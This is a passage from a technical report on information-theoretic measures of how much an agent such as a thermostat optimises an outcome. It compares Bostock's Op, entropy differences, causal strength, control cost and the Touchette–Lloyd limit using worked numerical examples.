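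H(F') − H(F) = ln(12.8/2) = ln 6.4 = 1.86 nats.

Bostock first subtracted them in the opposite order and got a negative score. With the order reversed, the score is 0.25 nats higher than Op, which is 1.61. F' varies partly because nobody corrects P' and partly because the agent keeps making irrelevant corrections. The score therefore credits the agent for avoiding harm that its own corrections cause only in the baseline.

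The error can be much worse for other agents. The table gives both scores for A = −kP, with the last column worked here.

| k | F | Op in nats | H(F') − H(F) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5P | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.2P | 1.61 | 1.86 |
| 2 | −P | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −2P | −0.69 | 0.46 |

At k = 2, the agent leaves the size of every disturbance unchanged, yet it gets the same score as an agent that halves them. At k = 3, it doubles every disturbance and still scores above zero.

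Bostock's correction is to condition on the agent's side of the split. We fix P'', find the entropy of F', and average over all the values P'' might have. Once P'' is fixed, A' is a constant and F' has a standard deviation of 10, whatever the constant is:

H(F' | P'') − H(F) = ln(10/2) = ln 5 = 1.609 nats.

This equals Op, as it does in the other rows of the table, and does not depend on μ or σ. Conditioning on A' instead of P'' would give the same answer, because P'' determines a deterministic agent's action and affects F' only through that action. The two answers differ only when the agent is random.

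With the conditioning, the baseline is very close to the frozen agent, but the frozen action is drawn from the agent's usual behaviour and the score is averaged over the draws.

The outcome can now be something like whether a light is on or off, not just a number with a derivative, but the measure requires a probability distribution, which Bostock had hoped to avoid.

### Cutting an arrow

Statisticians have used nearly the same operation for a different purpose. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, wanted to measure the strength of an arrow in a causal graph, partly so that modellers could decide which weak arrows to leave out. They imagine each arrow as a wire between two devices. Cutting the wire leaves the receiving device without an input, so they give it an independent copy of the variable the wire carried. The copy has the variable's ordinary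 distribution, because that is all someone at the cut could observe.

Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also keener to have it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of who wants one. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(actual distribution ‖ distribution after the cut),

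taken over all the variables in the graph together.

Cutting an arrow is different from ignoring it, and the difference is greatest for a deterministic agent. If P determines A, someone who knows P learns nothing more about F by looking at A, so the mutual information between A and F given P is zero, however much A affects F. Janzing and colleagues show that the strength of the arrow equals this mutual information plus a term for how much the cut changes the relation between P and F. For a deterministic agent, the strength therefore equals the second term.

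Bostock's split amounts to cutting the arrow from P to A. The strength of that arrow is the mutual information between P and A, so it depends only on how A responds to its causes and would be the same if A had no effect on F. For the measure to depend on the outcome F, we have to cut the arrow from A to F instead. This gives F' the same distribution as Bostock's split does.

In the running example both strengths are infinite, because exact equations between continuous quantities carry unlimited information. This report therefore works through an example with only two values per variable, where the strengths are easier to compare. Somebody sets a switch on the stairs to up or down at random (P), and the agent sets a second switch to match it (A). The light (F) can depend on the switches in various ways.

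| Wiring of the light | Light with the agent responding | Strength of P → A | Strength of A → F | H(F' given P'') − H(F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On when the switches differ | always off | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Depends only on the agent's switch | follows P | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
| Depends only on the other switch | follows P | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the agent removes all the uncertainty about the light, and in the second it causes all of it. Both agents have an equally strong causal influence on F, and only the entropy difference shows which one is steering the light towards one state. A divergence can't show this, because it is never negative and measures only how much two distributions differ.

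The strength also does not measure the agent's share of the outcome. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Janzing and colleagues never intended it as a measure of contribution. The paper distinguishes between information that a variable inherits from its causes and information that arises at the variable itself. A deterministic agent has only information inherited from its causes.

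Both methods require knowing what F would be for combinations of P and A that never occur. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn this from observation alone, even with the right graph. The problem is severe when the agent is deterministic. Someone who records the running example for years will find that F is always 0.2P and A is always −0.8P. These records fit F = P + A, where the entropy difference is 1.61 nats. They also fit F = 0.2P, where the agent has no effect and the score is zero, and F = −0.25A, where the disturbance acts only through the agent and the score is minus infinity. Determining which equation is right requires an experiment or prior knowledge of the system.

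If we know the equation for F, we can construct the baseline from records alone. Janzing and colleagues simulate an independent copy by shuffling the recorded values of a variable and recomputing whatever depends on it. For Bostock's measure, we would take the action from one recorded day, use it to recompute F for every other day, find the entropy of the results, and repeat with the actions from other days.

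### The entropy difference and the average of Op

In the running example, Op is 1.61 at every P, so its average is also 1.61, which equals the entropy difference. We derive below when this equality holds more generally.

Suppose F is a smooth, one-to-one function of P, both when the agent responds and when its action is fixed. Passing a random quantity through such a function adds the average logarithm of the function's slope to its entropy. This gives

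H(F) = H(P) + average of ln |dF/dP with A responding|

H(F' | P'') = H(P) + average of ln |dF/dP with A frozen|.

H(P) cancels when we subtract, and what remains has the same form as the average of Op, except that the average in the second line runs over independent values of P and A. Op uses the frozen derivative only at the action that belongs to each P, while the entropy difference uses it at every combination of disturbance and action.

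If the direct effect of P on F doesn't depend on A, the two measures agree. They also agree if the direct effect is a function of P multiplied by a function of A, because the logarithm of the product is a sum in which each term involves only one of the variables. The valve whose flow is the pressure times the opening is an example. In most other systems the measures differ.

The average of Op can hide differences between starting conditions. Suppose an air conditioner removes 80% of any excess heat but does nothing in the cold, and let P be the room's deviation from the desired temperature, with mean zero. Op is 1.61 nats in a warm room and zero in a cold one. The average of Op and the entropy difference are both 0.80 nats, though no room has a score near that. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) makes the same criticism of Janzing's strength, which does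 not show how different realisations can produce different amounts of influence.

Causal strength has a version for single states. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the mutual information between an agent's action and what happens next, given the current state. The paper proves that this is a pointwise form of Janzing's strength if the agent's choice of action doesn't depend on the state. That condition rules out the agents discussed here, which are interesting because they respond to the state. A deterministic agent would always score zero, because it has only one action in any given state.

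When F is not one-to-one in P, the entropy difference can show an effect that Op misses. Suppose an agent leaves positive values of P alone and reverses the sign of negative ones, so that F = |P|. An extra unit of P still moves F by one unit, up or down, so Op is zero everywhere except at P = 0, where the derivative doesn't exist. But F is never negative, so the sign of P can't be recovered from it. If P has mean zero, the entropy difference is ln 2, or 1 bit. The agent has clearly changed the outcome, and the entropy difference is the better measure here.

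As the distribution of P narrows around a point, the entropy difference approaches the value of Op there, provided that neither derivative is zero at that point. This happens because any smooth system is nearly linear over a small enough range. The result improves on Bostock's 2022 attempt, in which the adjusted score of the three-state system approached half the entropy of the starting distribution. It also means that the entropy difference still has some use in a deterministic universe, because its limit as the uncertainty vanishes is Op.

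### Changing the scale of the outcome

Op is the same whether someone records F or F³, but the entropy difference is not. A change from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves it alone, but a scale that stretches some parts of the range more than others adds different amounts to the two entropies:

new score = old score + average of ln |slope of the scale at F'| − average of ln |slope of the scale at F|.

Cubing stretches large values more than small ones. In the running example with μ = 0, the baseline outcomes are typically 6.4 times as large as the real ones, so the baseline gains far more entropy. These figures are worked here for the same agent and the same disturbances:

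| Outcome recorded as | Average Op in nats | Entropy difference in nats |
|---|---|---|
| F | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| F³ | 1.61 | 5.32 |
| Cube root of F | 1.61 | 0.37 |
| Ninth root of F | 1.61 | −0.04 |

The ninth root is an unlikely scale to use, but it shows that even the sign of the score can depend on the scale. Some common rescalings don't change the score. For example, if F is a musical pitch in octaves above or below a reference note, recording it in hertz leaves the score at 1.61, because the logarithm of the conversion's slope rises linearly with F, and F and F' have the same mean.

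A commenter on *Bridging expected utility maximization and optimization* points out that measuring entropy relative to a fixed reference only replaces the choice of scale with a choice of reference. Janzing's strength avoids both choices, because the divergence between two distributions of the same variables is the same on any one-to-one scale. However, the divergence can't distinguish steering from scrambling. The entropy difference can, but it depends on the scale. The scale matters less when the distribution of P is narrow. If P has mean 10 and standard deviation 0.1, the score for F³ comes back to 1.61.

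For a wide distribution, someone has to specify which differences in the outcome matter. One way is to sort outcomes into a few categories, such as too cold, comfortable and too hot. The entropy then depends on where the boundaries between categories lie, but not on how the categories are labelled.

### An agent that acts twice

Bostock wasn't sure whether the extension was valid. He said there cannot be several sets of arrows into and out of A, because they would interfere with the splitting of P. An example worked out for this report, in which an agent acts twice, shows the problem.

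The agent first sees P and removes 80% of it, leaving M = 0.2P. It then sees M and removes half, leaving F = 0.1P. P has a standard deviation of 10, so F has a standard deviation of 1. Op for the two actions together is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

Now we split P. The first action responds to P'', so the intermediate state is M' = P' − 0.8P''. If the second action responds to M', the state the agent would actually find, it again corrects the real disturbance, because M' contains P'. It halves M', so F' has a standard deviation of 5 once P'' is fixed. The score is ln(5/1), or 1.61 nats, which completely omits the second action's contribution.

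To remove the whole response, we must also split M. One way is to run a second copy of the whole system from P'', record both of the agent's actions, and replay them in the system that started from P'. The recorded actions are −0.8P'' and −0.1P''. With P'' fixed, these are constants, so F' has a standard deviation of 10 and the score is the correct 2.30 nats.

Janzing and colleagues would cut each arrow separately and use a new independent copy for each. For this agent, this also gives 2.30 nats if we condition on both copies. They chose separate copies because keeping the inputs correlated can hide an influence. If a variable depends only on whether two others differ, and those two are always equal, replacing them with a matching pair of copies doesn't change its value.

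Separate copies cause a different problem when both inputs belong to one agent. Suppose the power on the stairs is on or off at random (P), and the agent sets two switches, both up if the power is on and both down if it is off. The light needs power and switches that differ, so it never comes on. The agent's response to the power achieves nothing, since any matching pair of positions would have the same effect. Replaying its actions from another day keeps the switches matched, so the score is zero. With separate copies, the switches differ half the time, and the light then depends on the power, so the score is half a bit. The agent gets credit because the baseline breaks the coordination between its two actions.

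We also can't score the actions one by one and add up the results. Janzing and colleagues describe a sender that copies one bit onto several wires and a receiver that takes the majority value. With three wires, cutting any one has no effect, so each has a strength of zero, but all three together have a strength of 1 bit.

Replaying a whole history seems the best of these options, and Bostock did this when he froze his thermostats. It also works for the thermostat with a limited furnace, which eases off within θ degrees of the target. If the starting temperature is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 45 degrees, the conditions for agreement hold, so the entropy difference after 10 units of time equals the average of Op. Dividing the earlier integrals of Op by 40 degrees gives 3.0 nats for θ = 1 and 5.5 nats for θ = 0.5.

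Yet the final temperatures have a standard deviation of about 4.1 degrees in both cases, almost all of it due to rooms that start far from the target. The extra 2.5 nats come from rooms already close to 25 degrees, where the entropy difference, like the integral of Op, counts the removal of differences too small to notice.

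## Noise in the agent, in the dynamics and in the outcome

So far, P has been the only random quantity in the running example. But real sensors misread, and draughts reach a room after its thermostat has acted. With noise like this, Op and the entropy difference no longer agree, even though the equations are still linear.

Suppose the agent's sensor reads P + E instead of P, where E is an error with a standard deviation of 5 that has nothing to do with P. The agent applies its usual rule to the reading:

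A = −0.8(P + E)

F = P + A = 0.2P − 0.8E

The variances of independent quantities add, so F has a variance of 2² + 4² = 20 and a standard deviation of 4.47. If someone fixes the action, the sensor no longer matters and F has a standard deviation of 10, as before. The entropy difference is ln(10/4.47), or 0.805 nats, exactly half of what the agent scores with a perfect sensor. This difference also equals the mutual information between P and the reading.

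Now suppose the sensor is perfect but a draught N, also with a standard deviation of 5, affects the outcome directly, so that F = P + A + N. The agent can't do anything about N. F has a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²) = 5.39 with the response and √(10² + 5²) = 11.18 with the action fixed, so the score is 0.730. The draught adds more to F than the sensor error did, because the agent scales the sensor error down to 4. But the draught also increases the standard deviation with the action fixed, which partly offsets the reduction in the score.

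The table adds two cases. One has both kinds of noise, and in the other a clumsy agent with a perfect sensor adds its own noise to every action. All figures were calculated for this report, and scores are in nats. In the "redrawn" column, the baseline removes only the agent's response to P and keeps the agent's noise.

| Source of noise | SD of F with the response | SD of F with the action fixed | Entropy measure, action fixed | Entropy measure, agent's noise redrawn | Op |
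|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 1.609 | 1.609 | 1.609 |
| Sensor, SD 5 | 4.47 | 10 | 0.805 | 0.879 | 1.609 |
| Dynamics, SD 5 | 5.39 | 11.18 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 1.609 |
| Sensor and dynamics, SD 5 each | 6.71 | 11.18 | 0.511 | 0.571 | 1.609 |
| Agent's own actions, SD 10 | 10.20 | 10 | −0.020 | 0.327 | 1.609 |

### Why Op stays the same

On a day when P is 10 and the sensor error is 3, the agent's action is −10.4 and F is −0.4. To calculate Op, we change P to 11 and keep everything else about that day, including the error. If the agent responds, its action is −11.2 and F rises by 0.2, to −0.2. If the action stays at −10.4, F rises by 1, to 0.6. The error shifts all three outcomes equally, so it cancels when we subtract, as the sinusoid did in Bostock's thermostat. The ratio of the first rise to the second is therefore 0.2 on every day, and Op is ln 5.

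This comparison is counterfactual because it concerns what would have happened on that particular day, with that day's noise. The entropy measure instead compares the spread of F over all days under two conditions, one where the agent responds and one where someone intervenes to fix the action, so noise widens both distributions and doesn't cancel.

Op measures how much of a disturbance gets through, while the entropy measure reflects how predictable the final outcome is. The clumsy agent removes 80% of every disturbance but leaves F slightly less predictable than if it had done nothing.

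Additive noise doesn't affect Op, but noise that changes how strongly the agent responds does. Suppose an agent overreacts on half of all days, with A = −1.6P, and does nothing on the others. Its Op is 0.51 on the days when it acts and zero on the rest, so the average is 0.26.

Op can also depend on facts about the agent that never show up in its behaviour. Suppose the clumsy agent is a computer program and its noise comes from a random number generator, which calculates each number from a starting value called a seed. One version takes its seed from the clock, and another from the clock combined with the sensor reading. At any given P, both versions produce the same distribution of actions, so both have an entropy score of −0.02.

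Someone could watch the two programs for years without finding a difference in how they distribute their actions. But if P had been 11 instead of 10, the version that uses only the clock would have added the same random number, and F would have changed by 0.2. The other version would have added an unrelated number, and F would have changed by something like 14, in either direction. A smaller nudge to P wouldn't reduce that change much, but it would reduce the change in F with the action frozen. The ratio of the first change to the second therefore grows without limit as the nudge shrinks, and the derivative that Op needs doesn't exist.

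### What an experimenter can estimate

An experimenter can estimate the entropy measure if they can override the agent's action. They let the agent respond on randomly chosen days, fix its action at a set value on the others, and compare the spread of the outcomes. They don't have to know the equations or measure P. With 400 days of each kind and normally distributed outcomes, the standard error of the score is about 0.05 nats. If they can't assume normality, they have to estimate the shape of each distribution, which takes more data.

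*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) formally defines this procedure. The causal entropy of an outcome is the entropy that remains, on average, after an intervention sets some other variable to values drawn independently of everything else in the system. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* (2024) shows that causal entropy is a conditional entropy, so it equals H(F' | A') in the split version of the running example. The fixed-action score is therefore the causal entropy of F minus its ordinary entropy.

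Subtracting the other way round gives the causal information gain, the amount by which setting a variable reduces uncertainty about the outcome. This gain can be negative, even though ordinary conditioning can't increase entropy on average. *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* proves this with a system of two binary variables in which an intervention increases entropy. A negative gain is normal and desirable for a regulator, since fixing the action of a working thermostat makes the temperature harder to predict.

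*Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* shows that the score is zero if the agent has no effect on F. A nonzero score therefore proves that A affects F. In a model without loops, it also proves that F doesn't affect A, so running the experiment in reverse would give zero. Bostock's 2022 score couldn't establish the direction of the effect, because it treated the thermostat and the room symmetrically. An agent can also score zero despite having a large effect, if it turns every disturbance into its opposite.

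The experimenter still has to decide which values to set A to. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) argues that every measure of causation it reviews needs such a choice. If the measure uses the actual frequencies of a cause, a light switch's causal power over the bulb depends on how often the people in the house use it. The experimenter can instead make all settings equally likely, or consider only small changes around the actual state. As before, the choice makes no difference in the running example but can matter a lot for the valve.

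Estimating the score in the "redrawn" column requires a slightly different experiment. The experimenter moves the thermostat's sensor to another room, kept at a constant temperature, and lets the thermostat act on the readings from there. The thermostat's errors and imprecise actions continue, but it no longer responds to the weather.

Calculating Op requires the outcomes of the same day under two different P, with the noise unchanged. A simulation can repeat the day if the programmer saves the random seeds. In a physical system, someone has to know the equations, including how the noise enters them. They can then work out the day's noise from what they observed, as in the earlier sprinkler example, and recalculate the outcome for another P.

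If the experimenter can safely assume that all noise is additive, they can simply plot F against P and measure the slope, which is 0.2 when the agent responds and 1 when its action is fixed. The natural log of the ratio between these slopes is 1.609 nats in every row of the table. This method requires measuring P accurately, but it doesn't require repeating a day. For the agent with sensor noise, 400 days of data would be enough to estimate the slope of 0.2 to within about 0.02.

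Without this assumption, the shortcut can overstate Op. The agent that overreacts on half of all days also has an average slope of 0.2, because F is −0.6P on those days and P on the others. The shortcut would give it a score of 1.609, but its Op is never more than 0.51.

### When the baseline decides the sign

The clumsy agent scores −0.02 against a fixed action and +0.33 against a baseline in which its noise is redrawn. *Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* derives both baselines from the same split of P. Conditioning on A' fixes the action, including the agent's noise, while conditioning on P'' fixes only the disturbance that the agent responds to, so the agent's noise still varies.

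With the agent's noise redrawn, F' has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, compared with 10.2 for the real F. With the action fixed, the baseline's standard deviation is only 10. The two scores differ by 0.35 nats, which is how much the agent's noise would increase the spread of F if the agent didn't respond to P. The agent's response reduces the spread by 0.33 nats, slightly less than its noise adds. The fixed-action score becomes negative once the agent's noise exceeds 9.8.

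The fixed action is the right baseline for deciding whether to keep the agent or lock its controls in place. If locking the controls stops the noise, then −0.02 is the right score, since locking them would lose nothing. The redrawn baseline would be misleading for this decision because it doesn't count the agent's noise against it. An agent that only added noise would score zero against that baseline, even though it would make the outcome much less predictable.

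The redrawn baseline is better for finding out whether a part of a system is responding to disturbances at all, because a clumsy regulator looks passive or even harmful under the fixed-action baseline. The redrawn baseline is also right for noise that would continue without the response. Someone with a tremor who tries to hold a cup level in a moving car would still have the tremor if they stopped correcting for the car's movements. To tell whether their corrections help, we have to compare their hand with an equally shaky one that makes no corrections.

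Part of the disagreement is about what counts as part of the agent. If the modeller treats the clumsiness as part of the dynamics, so that A is the action the agent intends and the noise is added afterwards, the fixed-action score is also +0.33. This only moves the noise to a different box in the diagram, so a published score for a noisy agent means little unless the modeller states which noise belongs to the agent.

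### Outcomes that are not bell-shaped

The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its standard deviation, so either can be measured in place of the other. For other distributions, the two measures can give completely different results. Suppose an agent aims F at either +10 or −10, chosen at random, and the outcomes are normally distributed around the chosen point with a standard deviation of 0.5.

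In the baseline, F is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The agent's outcomes also have a standard deviation of 10, because they are nearly all 10 away from the mean. By variance the agent has achieved nothing. The entropy calculation goes

baseline: 1.42 + ln 10 = 3.72 nats

with the agent: 1.42 + ln 0.5 + ln 2 = 1.42 nats

where 1.42 is the entropy of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and ln 2 is the uncertainty about which point the agent chose. The difference is ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

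The table compares this agent with others, using the same baseline. The variance score is the logarithm of the ratio of the baseline's standard deviation to that of F.

| Where F ends up | Variance score, nats | Entropy score, nats | Average distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Near +10 or −10, at random | 0.00 | 2.30 | 10.0 |
| Always near +10 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 10.0 |
| Near +1,000 or −1,000, at random | −4.61 | 2.30 | 1,000 |
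| Near 0 (SD 1), but near 500 one time in a hundred | −1.60 | 2.25 | 5.8 |

Entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the possible outcomes are, so the agent that ends up a thousand units away scores the same as the one that ends up ten away. Rare disasters also barely change it. The last agent scores 2.25 nats, almost as much as it would without its occasional jump to 500, but measured by variance, it is much worse than no agent.

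Variance is the right summary when harm grows with the square of the deviation and the mean is the desired outcome. The rare jump then outweighs the ninety-nine good days. Variance is a poor summary if an error of 500 is no worse than an error of 50, or if several outcomes are acceptable.

Entropy is better when the outcomes are separate alternatives and the distance between them means nothing. A computer's memory cell, for instance, is designed to keep its voltage predictably near one of two levels, not near their average. But entropy can't distinguish a memory cell that goes to +10 when P is positive and −10 when P is negative from the agent that chooses at random, because both give the same distribution of F. The cell preserves one bit about P and the agent preserves none, so distinguishing them requires measuring the mutual information between P and F as well.

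Variance and entropy don't measure whether +10 was a good outcome, so if there is a target, the score should refer to it. If the target is zero, the ±10 agent is worse than no agent, with an average distance of 10 instead of 8. Its averaged rank-based score is about 0.38 nats, compared with 1 nat for doing nothing. If the target is to be within 1 of +10, the agent raises the chance of success from 4.8% to 48%. If being within 1 of −10 is equally acceptable, the chance rises from 9.7% to 95%.

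Wentworth's code in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, built from a distribution q that favours good outcomes, shows how these summaries fit together. The average length of a description splits into two terms:

average length = H(F) + D(F‖q).

The entropy measure includes only H(F), so an agent scores well for narrowing down the outcomes, whichever ones remain. The divergence adds a penalty for narrowing them down to the wrong ones. If q is a normal distribution around the target, the two terms add up to a constant plus a multiple of the average squared distance from the target, which is the variance plus the square of the error in the mean. If q has peaks at +10 and −10, the ±10 agent scores very well. The choice between variance and entropy therefore matters less once someone has said which outcomes they want, though the scale of the score still depends on q.

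### Todorov's control cost

Emanuel Todorov, a researcher in control theory, takes noise as the starting point. In Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, the system has passive dynamics p, which give the probabilities of the next state without any control. The agent replaces these with probabilities u of its own choosing, and pays for the difference:

cost in state x = q(x) + D(u‖p),

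where q(x) now stands for how undesirable the state is and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-state probabilities. In the supplement, Todorov calls the divergence a natural way to measure how "large" an action is, meaning how far it pushes the system from its default behaviour.

His simplest example is a fair coin with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The agent can bias the coin. Leaving it alone has an expected total cost of 0.5, and forcing it to land tails has a total cost of ln 2, or 0.69. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total of 0.38. Lowering it further would add more to the cost of biasing the coin than it would remove from the expected cost of heads.

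Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* gives an earlier version of the idea, using payment as an analogy for the divergence. In the analogy, the system follows its default behaviour unless the agent pays it to behave differently. The agent promises a payment for each possible next state, negative for those it wants to avoid, and the divergence is the expected payment.

In the running example, with a draught of standard deviation 5, the outcome is centred on P under the passive dynamics and on P + A under the controlled ones. By the formula already used for the heater, the KL divergence between the two distributions is A² ÷ (2 × 5²), or A²/50. At P = 10 the agent's action is −8, so the divergence is 1.28 nats. At P = 20 it is four times as large. The table gives the average divergence over P for several agents, as calculated for this report.

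| Agent's rule | Average control cost, nats | Entropy measure, nats |
|---|---|---|
| A = −0.8P | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| A = +0.8P | 1.28 | −0.51 |
| A = −8, always | 1.28 | 0 |
| A = −2P | 8.00 | 0 |

An agent that counteracts the disturbance has the same cost as one that amplifies it or one that pushes constantly in one direction. The agent with the highest cost turns each disturbance into its opposite, which leaves the distribution of F unchanged. Giving the agent with A = −0.8P the noisy sensor raises its average cost to 1.35 and lowers its entropy score to 0.51. The cost therefore measures effort rather than optimisation in either sense used here, since it doesn't indicate whether the outcome is better or more predictable.

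Control cost also depends on noise, which makes agents hard to compare. The same push has a hundred times the control cost if the draught's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 5. Without a draught, the passive outcome is certain, so any other outcome has a default probability of zero and the divergence is infinite. Todorov rules out actions that lead to such outcomes, partly to stop the agent from jumping straight to its goal. That makes sense when designing controllers, but it means that the original running example has no finite control cost. The passive dynamics are also a null action, so choosing them raises the same difficulties as choosing a null action for a car on a hill.

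Todorov used the divergence for practical reasons. Finding the best action normally requires a search through all the possibilities, but with this cost a formula gives the best action, and the remaining equation is linear. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, extend the method to the Rényi divergences, a family with an adjustable parameter α that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a special case, so the mathematics doesn't determine which divergence to use. In the running example with a draught, the control cost with a Rényi divergence would be α times as large.

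Neuroscientists have used the cost itself to measure how hard it is to move a brain from one state to another, given how the brain fluctuates by itself. *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge* treats this cost as the divergence between the brain's controlled and uncontrolled paths. For linear systems with noise, *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* shows that twice the divergence is exactly the expected squared control input, weighted by the noise and added up over time. The physical meaning of the cost is less clear. According to *Quantifying brain state transition cost via Schrödinger Bridge*, a more natural cost for a physicist would be the work needed to bring the transition about.

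Effort is most informative when compared with a measure of results. In the running example with a draught, cancelling the whole disturbance instead of 80% of it would raise the agent's average effort from 1.28 to 2 nats. Its entropy score would rise only from 0.73 to 0.80, because most of the variation that remains after 80% cancellation comes from the draught.

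## How the agent's information limits its effect

An agent can't counteract a disturbance that it knows nothing about. Op is zero if A doesn't depend on P, and Bostock takes this as a sign that an agent's ability to optimise is related to its ability to gather information about P.

The agent's information limits measures based on entropy, but is only loosely related to Op. Suppose the sensor in the running example has errors with a standard deviation of 500. The mutual information between P and A is then only 0.0002 nats, and the agent's erratic corrections give F a standard deviation of 400. Op is still 1.61, because additive noise cancels out of it.

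### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated an early version of this limit in 1956. His law of requisite variety concerns the number of different responses a regulator has. Suppose a dial starts in one of six positions, and an agent who can see it may either leave it alone or turn it by three places. The agent can turn the dial whenever it is at 4, 5 or 6, so that it always ends at 1, 2 or 3. No strategy can do better with these two actions. Each action moves different starting positions to different final ones, so at most two starting positions can end up in the same place. In general,

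number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The law applies only if, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. A button that sends the dial to position 1 from anywhere breaks this condition. An agent with only that button could remove all the variety without observing anything.

The equation F = P + A meets the condition. If a furnace has only two settings and acts once, it can at best halve a range of starting temperatures, for example from 40 degrees to 20. But the agent in the running example can choose any value of A, so the number of possible responses sets no limit. A more general limit also has to account for whether the agent can tell which response is needed, because having many responses is of little use if it can't.

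### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved such a limit. Their theorem compares the entropy of a system before and after a single action. If P is the state before the action and F the state after it,

H(P) − H(F) ≤ best open-loop reduction + I(P;A).

The best open-loop reduction is the largest drop in entropy the agent can achieve by taking the same action regardless of the state. Alfred Harwood, a researcher with the Dovetail group, gives the example of someone trying to block out noise. Earplugs reduce noise without any information about it. Noise-cancelling headphones can do better, but they must detect the incoming sound to produce its inverse.

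The original proof treats the agent, the system and their surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), give a simpler proof. Consider only the occasions on which the agent chose some particular action a. On those occasions it did just what an open-loop controller that always does a would have done, but the starting states were only the ones that led it to choose a. Therefore

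H(F given A = a) ≥ H(P given A = a) − best open-loop reduction.

Averaging over all the actions gives the same inequality for H(F given A) and H(P given A). Knowing the action can't increase the entropy of F on average, so H(F) is at least as large as H(F given A), and

H(F) ≥ H(P given A) − best open-loop reduction.

Subtracting both sides from H(P) gives the theorem, because H(P) − H(P given A) is the mutual information.

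The proof applies the open-loop limit separately to the states that led to each action, not to the full range of starting states. The best open-loop reduction must therefore be the largest across all starting distributions, which the 2000 paper doesn't state explicitly. An example worked here shows why this matters. A dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions, so its entropy is 2 bits. The left button moves the dial from position 2 to position 1 and otherwise does nothing. The right button first turns the dial by two places and then does the same as the left button.

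An agent that knows only whether the dial is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4) can always move it to position 1 by pressing left for the lower half and right for the upper. The agent has 1 bit of information and removes 2 bits of entropy. This equals the limit, which is the best open-loop reduction plus the agent's information, or 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The best open-loop reduction is 1 bit because, if the dial is known to be at 1 or 2, pressing left removes a whole bit without further information. Pressing either button blindly removes only half a bit, and using that figure instead would give a limit of 1.5 bits, less than the agent actually removes.

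Touchette and Lloyd's example is equivalent to a light that is on or off with equal probability, and a switch that reverses it. If the agent can't see the light, neither pressing the switch nor leaving it alone makes the light more predictable, so the open-loop term is zero. An agent who sees the light has 1 bit of information and can make sure the light is always off, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If the agent misperceives the light one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits of information. The light then ends up on one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the agent has removed the same 0.53 bits.

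The theorem gives only an upper limit, and an agent can use its information badly. Suppose the light is on 5% of the time. The same agent now has 0.12 bits of information, but if it always acts on what it sees, it will leave the light on 10% of the time. This makes the light 0.18 bits less predictable than if the agent had done nothing.

### The limit on the entropy measure

The entropy measure compares F with a baseline in which the agent's action A no longer depends on P. When F = P + A, the score can't exceed the mutual information between P and A, by a short argument worked out for this report.

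With the action fixed, F is P plus a constant, so it has the same entropy as P. The score is therefore H(P) − H(F). In the real system, F and P also differ by a constant once we know A, so H(F given A) = H(P given A). Writing each entropy as its value given A plus the corresponding mutual information, and subtracting, gives

score = I(P;A) − I(F;A).

Mutual information can't be negative, so the score is at most I(P;A). An agent reaches this limit only if F carries no information about what the agent did. If F is correlated with A, the agent could have removed some of the variation in F by acting a little more or less strongly.

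The table applies this to the running example, with a sensor that reads P + E. Scores are in nats.

| SD of the sensor error | I(P;A) | Score when A = −0.8 × reading | Fraction of the reading that would reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | −0.48 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.805 | 0.805 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 2.31 | 1.54 | 0.99 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.61 | 1 |

With a sensor error of 5, the agent scores half of ln 5, which is 0.80 nats or 1.16 bits, and no rule using the same sensor could score higher. The best fraction of the reading to subtract is the variance of P divided by the variance of the reading, here 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. Touchette and Lloyd derived the same formula after finding that the obvious controller, which subtracts the whole reading, is not optimal. That controller removes P completely but adds the sensor error, so in the running example it would leave F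 with a standard deviation of 5 and score 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

A perfect sensor makes the limit infinite, but the score stays at ln 5 because the agent removes only 80% of what it sees. Better information wouldn't help this agent, but a different rule would. When the sensor's errors are large, the agent instead does harm by trusting its sensor too much.

A draught N that arrives after the agent has acted lowers the limit. F then varies because of both P and N, so the limit is the mutual information between A and P + N. For a draught with a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 0.805 nats even if the agent knows P exactly. This is why, in the comparison with control cost, cancelling all of the disturbance P instead of 80% of it raised the score only from 0.73 to 0.80.

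### When the dynamics are not additive

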